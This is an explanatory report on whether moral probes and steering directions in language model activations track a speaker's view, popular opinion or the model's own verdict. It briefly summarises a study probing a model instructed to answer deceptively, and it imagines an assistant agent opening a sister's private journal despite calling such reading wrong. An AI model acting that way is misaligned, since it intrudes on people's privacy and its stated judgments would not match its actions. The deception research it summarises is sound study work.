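# Attributed and endorsed moral claims in language model activations

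## Three things a moral representation could track

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers encode. Some look for moral content, such as a pattern that appears when a text describes a theft but not when it describes a gift. Such a pattern could track whether somebody in the text condemned the act, whether most people would condemn it, or whether the model itself would call it wrong.

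Take two sentences. Owen reads his sister's diary. His uncle says this was fine.

After a model processes the story, its activations could represent any of three things. The first is the speaker's attitude, meaning the approval or disapproval of an act that a person in the text, or its narrator, expresses. Here, that is the uncle's view that "this was fine". The second is popular opinion, meaning what most people in a stated population, such as Owen's town, would say about the act. The third is the model's own assessment, roughly the verdict it gives when a user asks it directly whether Owen did wrong. In this story, "this was fine" is an attributed claim because the text assigns it to someone. It would be an endorsed claim only if the model also treated it as correct in its own answers and choices.

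In ordinary text, the verdicts of the uncle, the town and the model usually match, because people tend to condemn what their neighbours condemn and the model learned from what those people wrote. A researcher who finds a pattern separating acceptable from unacceptable acts therefore cannot yet tell whose verdict it tracks. To find out, the researcher needs cases where the verdicts differ. Since there are only two possible verdicts, one party must differ from the other two, which gives three kinds of case. The researcher can produce each kind by adding a little detail to the text.

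| What happened | Uncle | Most people in Owen's town | Model, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen was curious and opened the diary. | fine | wrong | wrong |
| The sister is missing and Owen wants to find her. The town thinks nobody may ever open another person's diary. | fine | wrong | fine |
| Owen was curious. The town thinks family members should have no secrets. | fine | fine | wrong |

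The last column is a guess about a typical assistant, not a measurement.

The question matters for goal edits, which are proposals to find a concept such as "right" inside an AI system and make the system pursue it. If the editors pick a direction that tracks the uncle's or the town's approval, the edited system may pursue approval regardless of the model's own judgment of the act.

### Words that nobody asserts

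The uncle says "fine" in every row of the table, so a detector of the word "fine" would look like a detector of his view. But a speaker can use the words for a view without asserting it. Geach's *Assertion* (1965), the classic treatment in the philosophy of logic, argues that a sentence can keep exactly the same content whether or not anyone puts it forward as true. Geach called this the Frege point, after the logician Gottlob Frege. For example, someone who says "If reading the diary was fine, Owen has nothing to apologise for" uses the words "reading the diary was fine" without saying that it was.

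Denial works in a similar way. Someone who says "It was not fine" repeats the uncle's words in order to reject them. Geach adds that to deny something is just to assert its negation, and that the negation can also appear unasserted, as in "If it was not fine, he should apologise." A model that follows such sentences therefore has to track what the clause means with the "not" included, and separately who, if anyone, endorses it.

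Geach's target included the theory that to call an act bad is to condemn it and not to describe it. His counterexample involves tormenting a cat, but the diary serves as well:

- If reading a diary is wrong, getting your little brother to read it is wrong.
- Reading a diary is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to read it is wrong.

The argument works only if "wrong" means the same thing each time, but the speaker doesn't condemn anyone in the first line. A part of the model that responded equally to "wrong" in the first two lines would be tracking the word's meaning, so labeling it disapproval would be a mistake.

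Reporting verbs add a complication that experiments can use, because changing the verb can reverse the narrator's view without changing the view attributed to someone else. "His uncle said that it was fine" leaves the narrator uncommitted. On Geach's analysis, "His uncle pointed out that it was fine" asserts both that the uncle maintained it was fine and, in the narrator's voice, that it was. "His uncle is under the illusion that it was fine" commits the narrator to the opposite, even when the sentence is placed after "if".

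Geach thought that, apart from such verbs, ordinary language has no expression that regularly marks assertion. Even "it is true that" can appear in an "if" clause, where the speaker isn't asserting what follows. Readers rely on the weaker clue that a sentence standing on its own in nonfiction is probably one the author means. This clue fails when someone is quoting or reciting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion gives the example of someone who speaks a line of poetry only for its sound.

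A trickier case is a sentence that stands alone, in the speaker's own voice, but doesn't express the speaker's judgment. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare described this case in 1952. He held that moral words serve mainly to guide action, so that sincere assent to "Owen ought to apologise" involves wanting him to do so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains. But he also allowed an "inverted commas" use of moral words, which Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) discusses at length in *Logic, Facts and Representation*. Someone who says you ought to call on certain neighbours may mean only that a generally accepted standard requires the visit. Likewise, Owen's cousin may call him a good boy and mean that he is the kind of boy teachers call good, without commending him.

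Hare also noted a "conventional" use, in which the speaker does commend something, but only as lip service, because everybody else does. Philosophers still argue over whether Hare's theory survives Geach's objection, since, as *The Frege Geach Problem* puts it, moral sentences inside an "if" clause do not prescribe anything. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because both men accept that a speaker can use a moral word without condemning or commending anything.

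### Reading activations and changing them

At each layer, the model computes a vector *h* of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word). These vectors are the activations. A direction is another vector in the same space, along which some property of the text varies.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A researcher feeds the model many short stories like Owen's, labels each one "fine" or "wrong", and fits a direction, the vector *w*, so that the score *w · h* is high for one label and low for the other.

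A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, *h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where most of the weights *f*ᵢ are zero. Each *d*ᵢ is a feature. Researchers name each feature by guessing what it represents from the texts that make it active.

The remaining methods change the model's activations. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this in 14 open-weight models with pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", each followed by "is morally". They ran the mocking version, copied in the output of one attention head (a component that brings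 information forward from earlier tokens) from the comforting version, and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards approval. Ablation removes something from the activations, for example by subtracting a feature's contribution *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv* for some strength *α*.

The interventions are necessary because a probe can detect information that the model does not use. In a non-moral example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny networks to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of how deeply nested each position was correlated at 0.67 with the truth. Removing the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking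 the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Further tests suggested that the nesting information helps the network determine which positions to attend to, so it may not be entirely unused.

The result is less clear-cut in a full-sized model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for factual truth in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model instructed to answer True/False questions deceptively. It ranked the same sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it, and the top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that only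 the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. The gap shrinks to 12.2% against 8.5% when the rankings come from one half of the data and the test from the other, so the features the probe weights most heavily do affect the answer, but weakly. In one run, 86 of 90 flips went from True to False, so the ablation pushed the answer in one direction rather than making the model more honest.

For moral prompts, the best evidence comes from Liga and colleagues, though it concerns which kind of standard applies rather than whose verdict is given. The models they tested could distinguish moral matters from matters of etiquette or prudence. When the researchers removed the direction that encodes this distinction from eight of the smaller models, the preference for the better act in a moral pair fell by only 2 to 11% in seven of them. Removing the output of ten attention heads reduced the preference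 by a fifth to a quarter, as much for etiquette and prudence as for morals.

In one small Llama model, researchers found 91 features that separated moral from neutral prompts, but the features were mostly responding to the word "morally", so labeling them as moral would have been a mistake. Their average activation on the moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced the final word "morally" with "typically". On neutral prompts about things like the weather, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts ended in "morally". Quotations and "if" clauses can contain such a word without expressing anyone's moral judgment.

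A failed probe also proves little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the count, even though probes could recover almost no count information from those activations.

### Whose verdict is the model's own?

Readers can check the uncle's view in the text, and a survey can establish what the town thinks. There is no comparable way to establish what the model thinks, because it is unclear who would hold that view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that a language model learns from its training text to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally talk to. The uncle is also a persona if the model has to write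 his next line. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. If that holds for moral views, a direction for "disapproves" may represent the uncle's disapproval as well as the Assistant's.

A model's answers to moral questions change with the persona it is given. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) had 15 models fill in a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. The typical spread between characters was 0.66 to 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

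One could reply that the Assistant is a role and the real verdict belongs to whatever is playing it. Rønnow-Rasmussen recounts Hare's example of an actor who finds a real fire backstage and must shout something other than "Fire!", or people may take it for a line in the play. Actors have an agreed way of stepping out of a role, but a language model has none that researchers know of, and there may be nobody behind the role to step out of it. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is, and describe a spectrum from a network with alien aims of its own to a neutral simulator in which all the aims belong to the characters.

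One of their observations shows how hard the boundary is to draw. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decided the task, with heads for a dice calculation and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The Assistant's preference seems to have influenced words that were supposed to be the user's. A preference between tasks is only arguably a moral verdict, and the essay does not treat the result as settling much.

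*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues instead that beliefs are best ascribed to the character, which a user and one or more models sustain together in a conversation. On that view, "the model's own assessment" is slightly loose, since the assessment belongs to a character and the activations belong to a network that helps produce that character. Asking the model which character is really its own is unlikely to help, because *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models could not consistently recognise even their own earlier outputs.

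This report modestly defines the model's own assessment as the verdict the model gives as its default assistant character when a user asks directly and the prompt contains nobody's opinion. In Owen's case, this means removing the uncle and the town's customs from the prompt, keeping the facts, and asking whether Owen did wrong. If the sister is in fact missing, the prompt should still say so. The question should also be asked more than once, because models differ widely in how consistently they repeat a moral rating.

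This definition picks out a behaviour that researchers can measure, but it does not guarantee sincerity. A model that answers "wrong" might be doing what Hare called paying lip service, repeating the usual commendations and condemnations because its training text is full of them. Hare tied sincere assent to action, which is a good reason to look at a model's choices as well as its answers. Suppose a model tells Owen that reading the diary was wrong. The next day, working as an agent on the family computer, it opens the sister's private journal to answer his question about her weekend plans. That choice gives little sign that the model endorses what it told him.

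## How popular opinion enters moral probes through their training labels

To find a moral direction, researchers usually start with a few hundred or a few thousand short descriptions of acts, sorted into two classes such as "fine" and "wrong". Then they either train a probe to tell the classes apart or average the activations in each class and subtract one average from the other.

Neither method accounts for why an act is in its class. The labels often come from a crowd of paid raters, in which case a label for Owen's story would record what most of the raters thought of reading the diary. That is a popular opinion among the raters, not in Owen's town.

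### What the raters judged

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built a dataset called ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Another common source is the moral foundations vignettes, a set of one-sentence scenes from 2015. They follow moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes liberty. The raters answered rather different questions:

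| Material | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short everyday scenarios | Crowd workers | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong |
| ETHICS, long everyday scenarios | Reddit users | Whether the person posting was in the wrong |
| ETHICS, justice | Crowd workers | Whether an everyday reasonable person might offer a given justification |
| ETHICS, well-being | Crowd workers | Which of two events a typical person from the US would find more pleasant |
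| Moral foundations vignettes | Survey respondents | How wrong the act was, and which foundation it violated |

The justice and well-being questions are about other people's views. Raters give their own verdicts on the everyday scenarios, but the researchers pool those verdicts, so the resulting labels are also popular opinions.

Hendrycks and colleagues present the everyday scenarios as a test of knowledge about what should be, as opposed to what is. But they also describe the task as predicting whether people would react positively or negatively to an act, which is a fact about people. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) contains the same ambiguity. It distinguishes commonsense morality from mere descriptions of what a society believes, but elsewhere describes it as "anchored in societal norms and moral correctness".

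ETHICS also leaves out contested cases on purpose. It avoids topics such as mercy killing. Several workers relabeled each scenario, and those with low agreement were dropped. Reddit posts were kept only if they had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. This gives clean labels, but it probably removes many acts on which a model and the public would differ. About 1,000 contested posts went into a separate set. The language models of the time were poor at telling these from the clear cases, scoring 56 to 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

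Nearly every vignette shows a violation, such as a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin to make it perform. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* had respondents rate 21 of them from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). The survey replaced an American ambassador who jokes about Americans in Britain with a Polish one in Germany, presumably because its respondents would care more about that betrayal. Interpretability researchers mostly label the vignettes by moral foundation instead of by these ratings, so their directions separate one kind of wrong from another.

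An early "moral direction" was fitted without human ratings. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a small model from before the chatbot era. They turned acts into questions such as "Should I lie?", computed a vector for each, and took the direction along which the vectors varied most, which accounted for about 26% of the variation. They then used human ratings to evaluate the direction. In one of two surveys, 29 students answered yes or no to 117 such questions, and an act's human score was the share who said yes.

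Schramowski and colleagues adopted a descriptive definition of morality, attributed the norms they measured to the unknown group of people who wrote the training text, and warned against using the model for moral advice. BERT also had no assistant character, so nobody could have compared the direction with the model's own assessment. In a modern assistant, researchers can compare the writers' norms with the assistant's own assessment, and a probe trained on the same kind of label can pick up both.

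### How one label picks up three verdicts

Suppose a model does represent all three verdicts separately. Write *s* for the speaker's attitude, *p* for popular opinion and *m* for the model's own assessment. Each is +1 if the verdict on an act is "fine" and −1 if it is "wrong", and each is "fine" for half of the acts. The activations are then

*x* = *s*·*u* + *p*·*v* + *m*·*w* + noise,

where *u*, *v* and *w* are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. A researcher who wants popular opinion is looking for *v*. She labels the acts by *p* and subtracts the class averages.

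Consider first the acts that the town approves of. Here *p* is always +1, so the average contains all of *v*, and the noise averages out. But the model approves of most of these acts too. If the town and the model agree 95% of the time, the average of *m* over these acts is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Because the verdicts are balanced, this number is also the correlation between *p* and *m*, written *r*(*pm*). The uncle's verdict behaves in the same way, so the average is *v* + *r*(*pm*)·*w* + *r*(*ps*)·*u*. The average for the acts the town condemns is the same with every sign reversed. Half the difference between the two is therefore

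*v* + *r*(*pm*)·*w* + *r*(*ps*)·*u*.

With 95% agreement between each pair, this comes to *v* + 0.9*w* + 0.9*u*, which is nearly an equal mix. Its cosine with *v* is 0.62, and its cosine with each of the other two is 0.56. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

On ordinary data the mixture is hard to notice. If every pair agrees 95% of the time, all three parties agree on 92.5% of acts, and each of the three is the odd one out on 2.5%. The three versions of Owen's story are examples of those rare cases. Ignoring noise, the direction gives them these scores:

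| Version of the story | Uncle | Town | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen was curious | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.9 − 1 − 0.9 = −1.0 |
| The sister is missing | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.9 − 1 + 0.9 = +0.8 |
| The town dislikes family secrets | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.9 + 1 − 0.9 = +1.0 |

A positive score means "fine". The sign of the score is in effect a majority vote of the town, the uncle and the model. It matches the town's view on 97.5% of acts and differs exactly when the uncle and the model both disagree with the town, as in the second row.

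Relabeling the acts with the model's own verdicts barely helps when the parties agree this often. The resulting direction would be *w* + 0.9*v* + 0.9*u*, whose cosine with the first one is 0.996.

The equation is simpler than any real model. The three signals may differ in strength. If the model's own assessment moved the activations three times as much as popular opinion, a direction with popular labels would contain 2.7 parts *w* to one part *v*. In many datasets nobody in the text comments on the act, so the uncle's term drops out, leaving *v* + 0.9*w*. The equation also assumes that the model represents the three verdicts separately. If it had a single direction for disapproval, regardless of who disapproved, no set of labels could split that direction into three.

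### When regression separates them

A probe fitted by regression can do better than one built from class averages, because regression finds the weights that best predict the label and can discount a signal that adds nothing to the prediction. Without noise, *v* alone predicts the town's verdict perfectly, so least-squares regression puts no weight on *u* or *w*. This works if the activations carry all three verdicts, there is little noise, and the data contain enough acts on which the parties disagree, but any of these conditions can fail.

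When noise blurs the reading of the town's verdict, a probe can read it more accurately by also using the uncle's and the model's verdicts, which are usually the same. Suppose every direction has independent noise of the same size. With 95% agreement and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the best probe gives *u* and *w* each 3% as much weight as *v*. This rises to 22% at 0.3 and to 70% at 1, where the noise is as large as the signals. Class averages give 90%, which is not much higher. Researchers often penalize large weights to stop a probe from overfitting, and in this calculation the penalty has the same effect as extra noise.

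If the model doesn't represent popular opinion, the term in *v* is missing and the probe uses the best substitute. A probe that read only the model's own assessment would still predict the town's verdict correctly 95% of the time, so a probe can be highly accurate even if *v* doesn't exist.

Cases where the parties disagree are scarce. Among 1,000 acts, one party would dissent on 75, with each party dissenting on 25. A training set of 64 examples would therefore include about five such cases, and filters like those in ETHICS may leave even fewer. Since activation vectors have thousands of entries, a probe can fit 64 examples perfectly in many ways, most of which don't isolate one party's verdict.

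### Directions for moral foundations

Two studies from 2026 look for directions that correspond to the moral foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 open-weight models. Half were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The researchers had GPT-5 mini write new vignettes in the style of the originals until each category had more than 200, and human experts reviewed them. To get a direction for care, they took the average activations for care vignettes and subtracted the average for vignettes about "social norms" (breaches of convention).

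The social-norms class doesn't measure popular opinion, despite its name. Most people may disapprove of both bad manners and cruelty. Subtracting one from the other cancels some of that disapproval, but if people condemn cruelty more strongly, the extra disapproval remains in the direction. The same is true of disapproval by a speaker or by the model. The contrast can show that a model treats moral violations differently from conventional ones, which is close to what Liga and colleagues found with their etiquette prompts.

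Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had sorted by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the directions significantly separated the foundation's posts from baseline posts at the best layer, but the gaps were fairly modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, yet in the median base model a random authority post outscored a random baseline post only about 61% of the time. An appendix describes the baseline posts as non-moral, so a general direction for moral topics could have produced much of the gap.

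The steering results are stronger. The researchers added varying amounts of each direction to the models' activations while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings on the matching items rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. In the seven models with assistant training, these ratings are fairly close to the model's own assessment, so the directions affect that assessment. But a mixed direction would also affect it, because adding *v* + 0.9*w* + 0.9*u* increases the *w* part along with the rest. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a direction is free of popular opinion.

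Some of the directions' components look more like topics than moral judgments. Yu and colleagues listed the sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction, using descriptions that GPT-5.1 wrote and people checked. In one Llama model, the authority features included mentions of assistant professors and polite, expert-style answers. In a Qwen model, a care feature responded to descriptions of low-calorie food. Even so, steering with the ten closest features moved the questionnaire answers more than steering with the full direction did in 17 of 20 comparisons.

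Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used sentence pairs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of crowd labels. In each pair, one sentence involved a given moral foundation and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Automatic filtering left 40 pairs for each of six foundations, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Any popular opinion in these labels comes from what Claude had learned about which matters count as moral.

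Probes on three base models from the research institute Ai2 distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones almost perfectly, though each test had only 16 sentences. The six moral directions also have something in common. In the smallest model, the average cosine between them was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, that Reblitz-Richardson handled in the same way.

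It isn't clear what the directions represent. Reblitz-Richardson points out that it could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be upsetting or uplifting, but did not run the control that would test this. It could also be disapproval, no matter whose. The labels record only that a sentence raises a moral matter, so we can't tell from them whose moral judgment, if any, the directions represent.

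The same limitation affects a claim about dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell moral dilemmas from neutral sentences. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. About 12% of each probe's direction lay in the plane of the two moral foundations in conflict, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs, and the two foundations contributed about equally. The paper concludes that the model represents the conflict and not a judgment it has already made. But the labels didn't indicate which side was right, so nothing in the training would have led the probes to pick up a judgment even if the model had made one.

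Two of the paper's robustness checks bear on the algebra above. In the first, class averages gave directions that overlapped more than the probes' directions did, with a mean cosine of 0.41 against 0.22 at the first layer. This fits the prediction that averages keep more of what correlated properties share, although the overlap here is between kinds of moral concern, not between parties. In the second, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions from 30 of the original vignettes in a larger model. Their cosines with the directions from Claude's sentences were all positive but low, ranging from 0.07 for authority, where the two directions were almost at right angles, to 0.21 for liberty. With only five vignettes per foundation, the estimates are noisy, so some of the mismatch is probably due to chance.

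All of Reblitz-Richardson's models and half of Yu and colleagues' are base models. Base models have no default assistant whose judgments a direction could track, so their moral directions must come from patterns in what people write. Assistant training had no uniform effect on the directions. In Yu and colleagues' data, it increased separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in a small Llama model and reduced it for all five moral foundations in a small Qwen model.

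### What agreement with human ratings can show

When a probe predicts human ratings of acts it wasn't trained on, the model's activations must contain some morally relevant information that correlates with the ratings. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whose verdicts that information represents, because the verdicts of anyone who mostly agrees with the raters would predict the ratings about as well. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that Indian annotators matched 93.9% of the everyday-morality labels in ETHICS, which came from people in other countries. A probe that matched 94% of those labels could be tracking the original raters' opinion, Indian opinion or the model's own assessment.

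A probe may also pick up wording rather than a moral verdict. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on ETHICS labels in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In a Llama model with 70 billion, the probes' accuracy ranged from 84% for well-being to 95% for virtues. But when Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model picked option A or option B, but didn't make it pick the ethical option more often. The probes seem to have relied partly on phrasing that happens to correlate with certain labels in ETHICS. This phrasing is a fourth signal, which the equation leaves out, and it mixes in the same way as the others.

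Other labels depend on wording by design. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activations for vices from those for virtues, which is closer to a contrast between right and wrong. They built their sentences around keywords from a dictionary of moral terms. In one pair, a visitor to an animal shelter expresses "compassion" by volunteering or "apathy" by ignoring the animals. Nobody rated the acts, and a direction that followed the keywords would separate the classes just as well. The small Llama model in Section 1 had features that followed the word "morally", which suggests this could happen.

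### Popular opinion and the model's verdict side by side

How badly the verdicts mix depends on how often they agree, which varies with the material. The 95% in the calculation is plausible for clear-cut acts like those in ETHICS, but agreement is much lower on hard cases. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models a set of ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, and surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. They classified each response as breaking the moral rule, keeping it or undecided. The best-matching model from each provider agreed with the survey between 35% and 65% of the time.

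People and models also responded to different details. The share of people willing to break the rule rose by about 12 percentage points when the person at risk became a relative or someone else close, but by only 8 when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking it. Most models, by contrast, shifted furthest when the benefits were explicit. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that researchers could find plenty of cases where *p* and *m* differ if they stopped filtering them out.

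Sauter and Schirmer compared the models' verdicts with a survey, though, and did not ask the models to predict the survey's results. A model that advises against breaking a rule for one's family might also represent, separately from its own verdict, that most people would break it. Or it might not represent that people would disagree. Its answers to the dilemmas would look the same in both cases.

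The closest evidence from activations about a named culture's opinions comes from comparing languages. Hu and colleagues trained probes on English and Chinese sentences in Llama models and tested each on the other language. For care, the Chinese probes did about 28 percentage points better on English than the English probes did on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, the English probes transferred better, by about 30 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese ideas of care are broader, citing the Confucian virtue of *ren*, or benevolence. But the English and Chinese sentences came from different dictionaries, which could also explain the gap. A model can also process a Chinese sentence about care without representing what people in China believe about it.

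None of these studies measures popular opinion and the model's own assessment separately in activations. Researchers would have to ask the model both whether Owen did wrong and whether most people in his town would say so, choose stories where the two answers differ, and look for a separate signal for each. Without this test, the *v* in the equation is an assumption, because a model could have a distinct representation of what most people think or could work out the answer only when asked.

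## How models represent what someone else believes or feels

Researchers have run tests of this kind on beliefs, factual truth and emotions, where it is easier to make a character's view differ from the model's. For example, one sentence can give a character a false belief, and the facts determine who is right. Except for one direction for ethics questions, the results in this section are about these cases, not moral claims.

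### A character's belief and the facts of the story

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and labeled both whether Noor would believe it and whether it was true. The two labels differ when Noor misses the swap.

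They gave these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and one to predict whether the character believed it. Truth could be predicted from many heads. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some heads carried both labels. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, a 2025 study, applied the same kind of probe to a video model and found many heads that captured the character's belief.

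When the model had to choose between two options for what the character believed, it tended to pick the one that was true in fact. It was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the event, but 33% if the character had not. Steering along the direction for the character's belief did not help in the unseen cases, where accuracy was 30%. Contrasting the character's belief with the facts did help. Steering along a direction for "true for the character, false in fact" raised accuracy in the unseen cases to 66%, although accuracy in the seen cases fell to 85%.

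Zhu and colleagues interpret the label for truth as the model's own belief. But the model's only information about the milk comes from the narrator, so the probe may be tracking what the narrator asserts. A moral version of this case would be a story whose narrator says that Owen did wrong. A direction that tracked this statement would represent a speaker's attitude, even if the model endorsed the same claim.

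### How a search for knowledge found Alice's opinion

Labels bring in popular opinion, as Section 2 explained, so a method that needs no labels is attractive. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an attempt to find what a model knows in this way. It turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). It then normalises the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. Finally, it fits a probe *p*, with values between 0 and 1, to make this loss as small as possible when summed over all questions:

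[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement. The probe's answer to the question is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). The hope was that little besides knowledge would make both terms small.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can perfectly satisfy the training objective of contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a character named Alice would answer yes. Let *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ be a question paired with the answers yes and no, and let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* then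 has zero loss.

1. Since 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − (1 − *h*) = *h*, the first term is (*h* − *h*)² = 0.
2. Either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0, so the smaller of the two is 0 and the second term is 0.
3. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below 0, and this one is optimal.
4. The probe's answer is (*h* + *h*)/2 = *h*, which is Alice's answer.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to give Alice's answers by replacing *p* with 1 − *p* for both texts of each question where it disagrees with her. This doesn't change the first term of the loss, (*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1)². The second term also stays the same in a corrected version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 alike, so the new probe has the same loss as the original.

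The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A direction that encoded only Alice's opinion would fail, because her opinion is the same in both texts of a pair and the first term requires their scores to differ. The probe must track something that changes between the two texts, such as whether the final answer agrees with Alice.

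Experiments suggest that models represent something like another person's belief. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether each was positive or negative. A modified prompt introduced Alice as an expert and added, at random, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the original prompt, but with the modified one they predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the reviews. Ending each prompt with a random "Banana" or "Shed" also reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the word every time.

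The model's activations still represented the reviews, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. In plots of the activations, the texts fell into two groups by her opinion, and within each group they separated by the review. Her opinion did not always have to be explicit. When the prompt described her general position and the task was to classify topics, almost half of the CCS probes learned her view on the examples where it mattered. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

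The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate a speaker's attitude, though. The prompt also said that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, so the probes may have detected popular opinion. The correct answer was also an attitude, since it was the reviewer's opinion of the film.

### Removing Alice

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Among the prompts in which Alice says "positive", every text ending in "positive" agrees with her and every text ending in "negative" disagrees. If a researcher normalises these prompts separately from the others, agreement with Alice is constant within each of the two sets of texts, so normalisation removes it.

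The researcher doesn't need to know about Alice in advance. The method averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever differs between them, including which answer is true. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages by their most prominent remaining differences, and the researcher normalises each group separately.

On Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS on reviews with Alice's opinion from 56% to 77%, compared with 85% for a probe trained on labels. The accuracy of a simpler unsupervised method barely changed, from 68% to 69%. Alice's opinion also interfered less than in the original experiment. Without the repair, most CCS probes were near chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned her opinion.

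The repair would probably work less well on moral verdicts from ordinary text, because an uncle's opinions aren't random as Alice's were. With the scoring and the 95% agreement from Section 2, the model's verdict averages 0.9 among stories where the uncle says "fine". Subtracting that average removes 81% of the variation in the model's verdict along with the uncle's opinion. Rescaling amplifies what remains, but also the noise.

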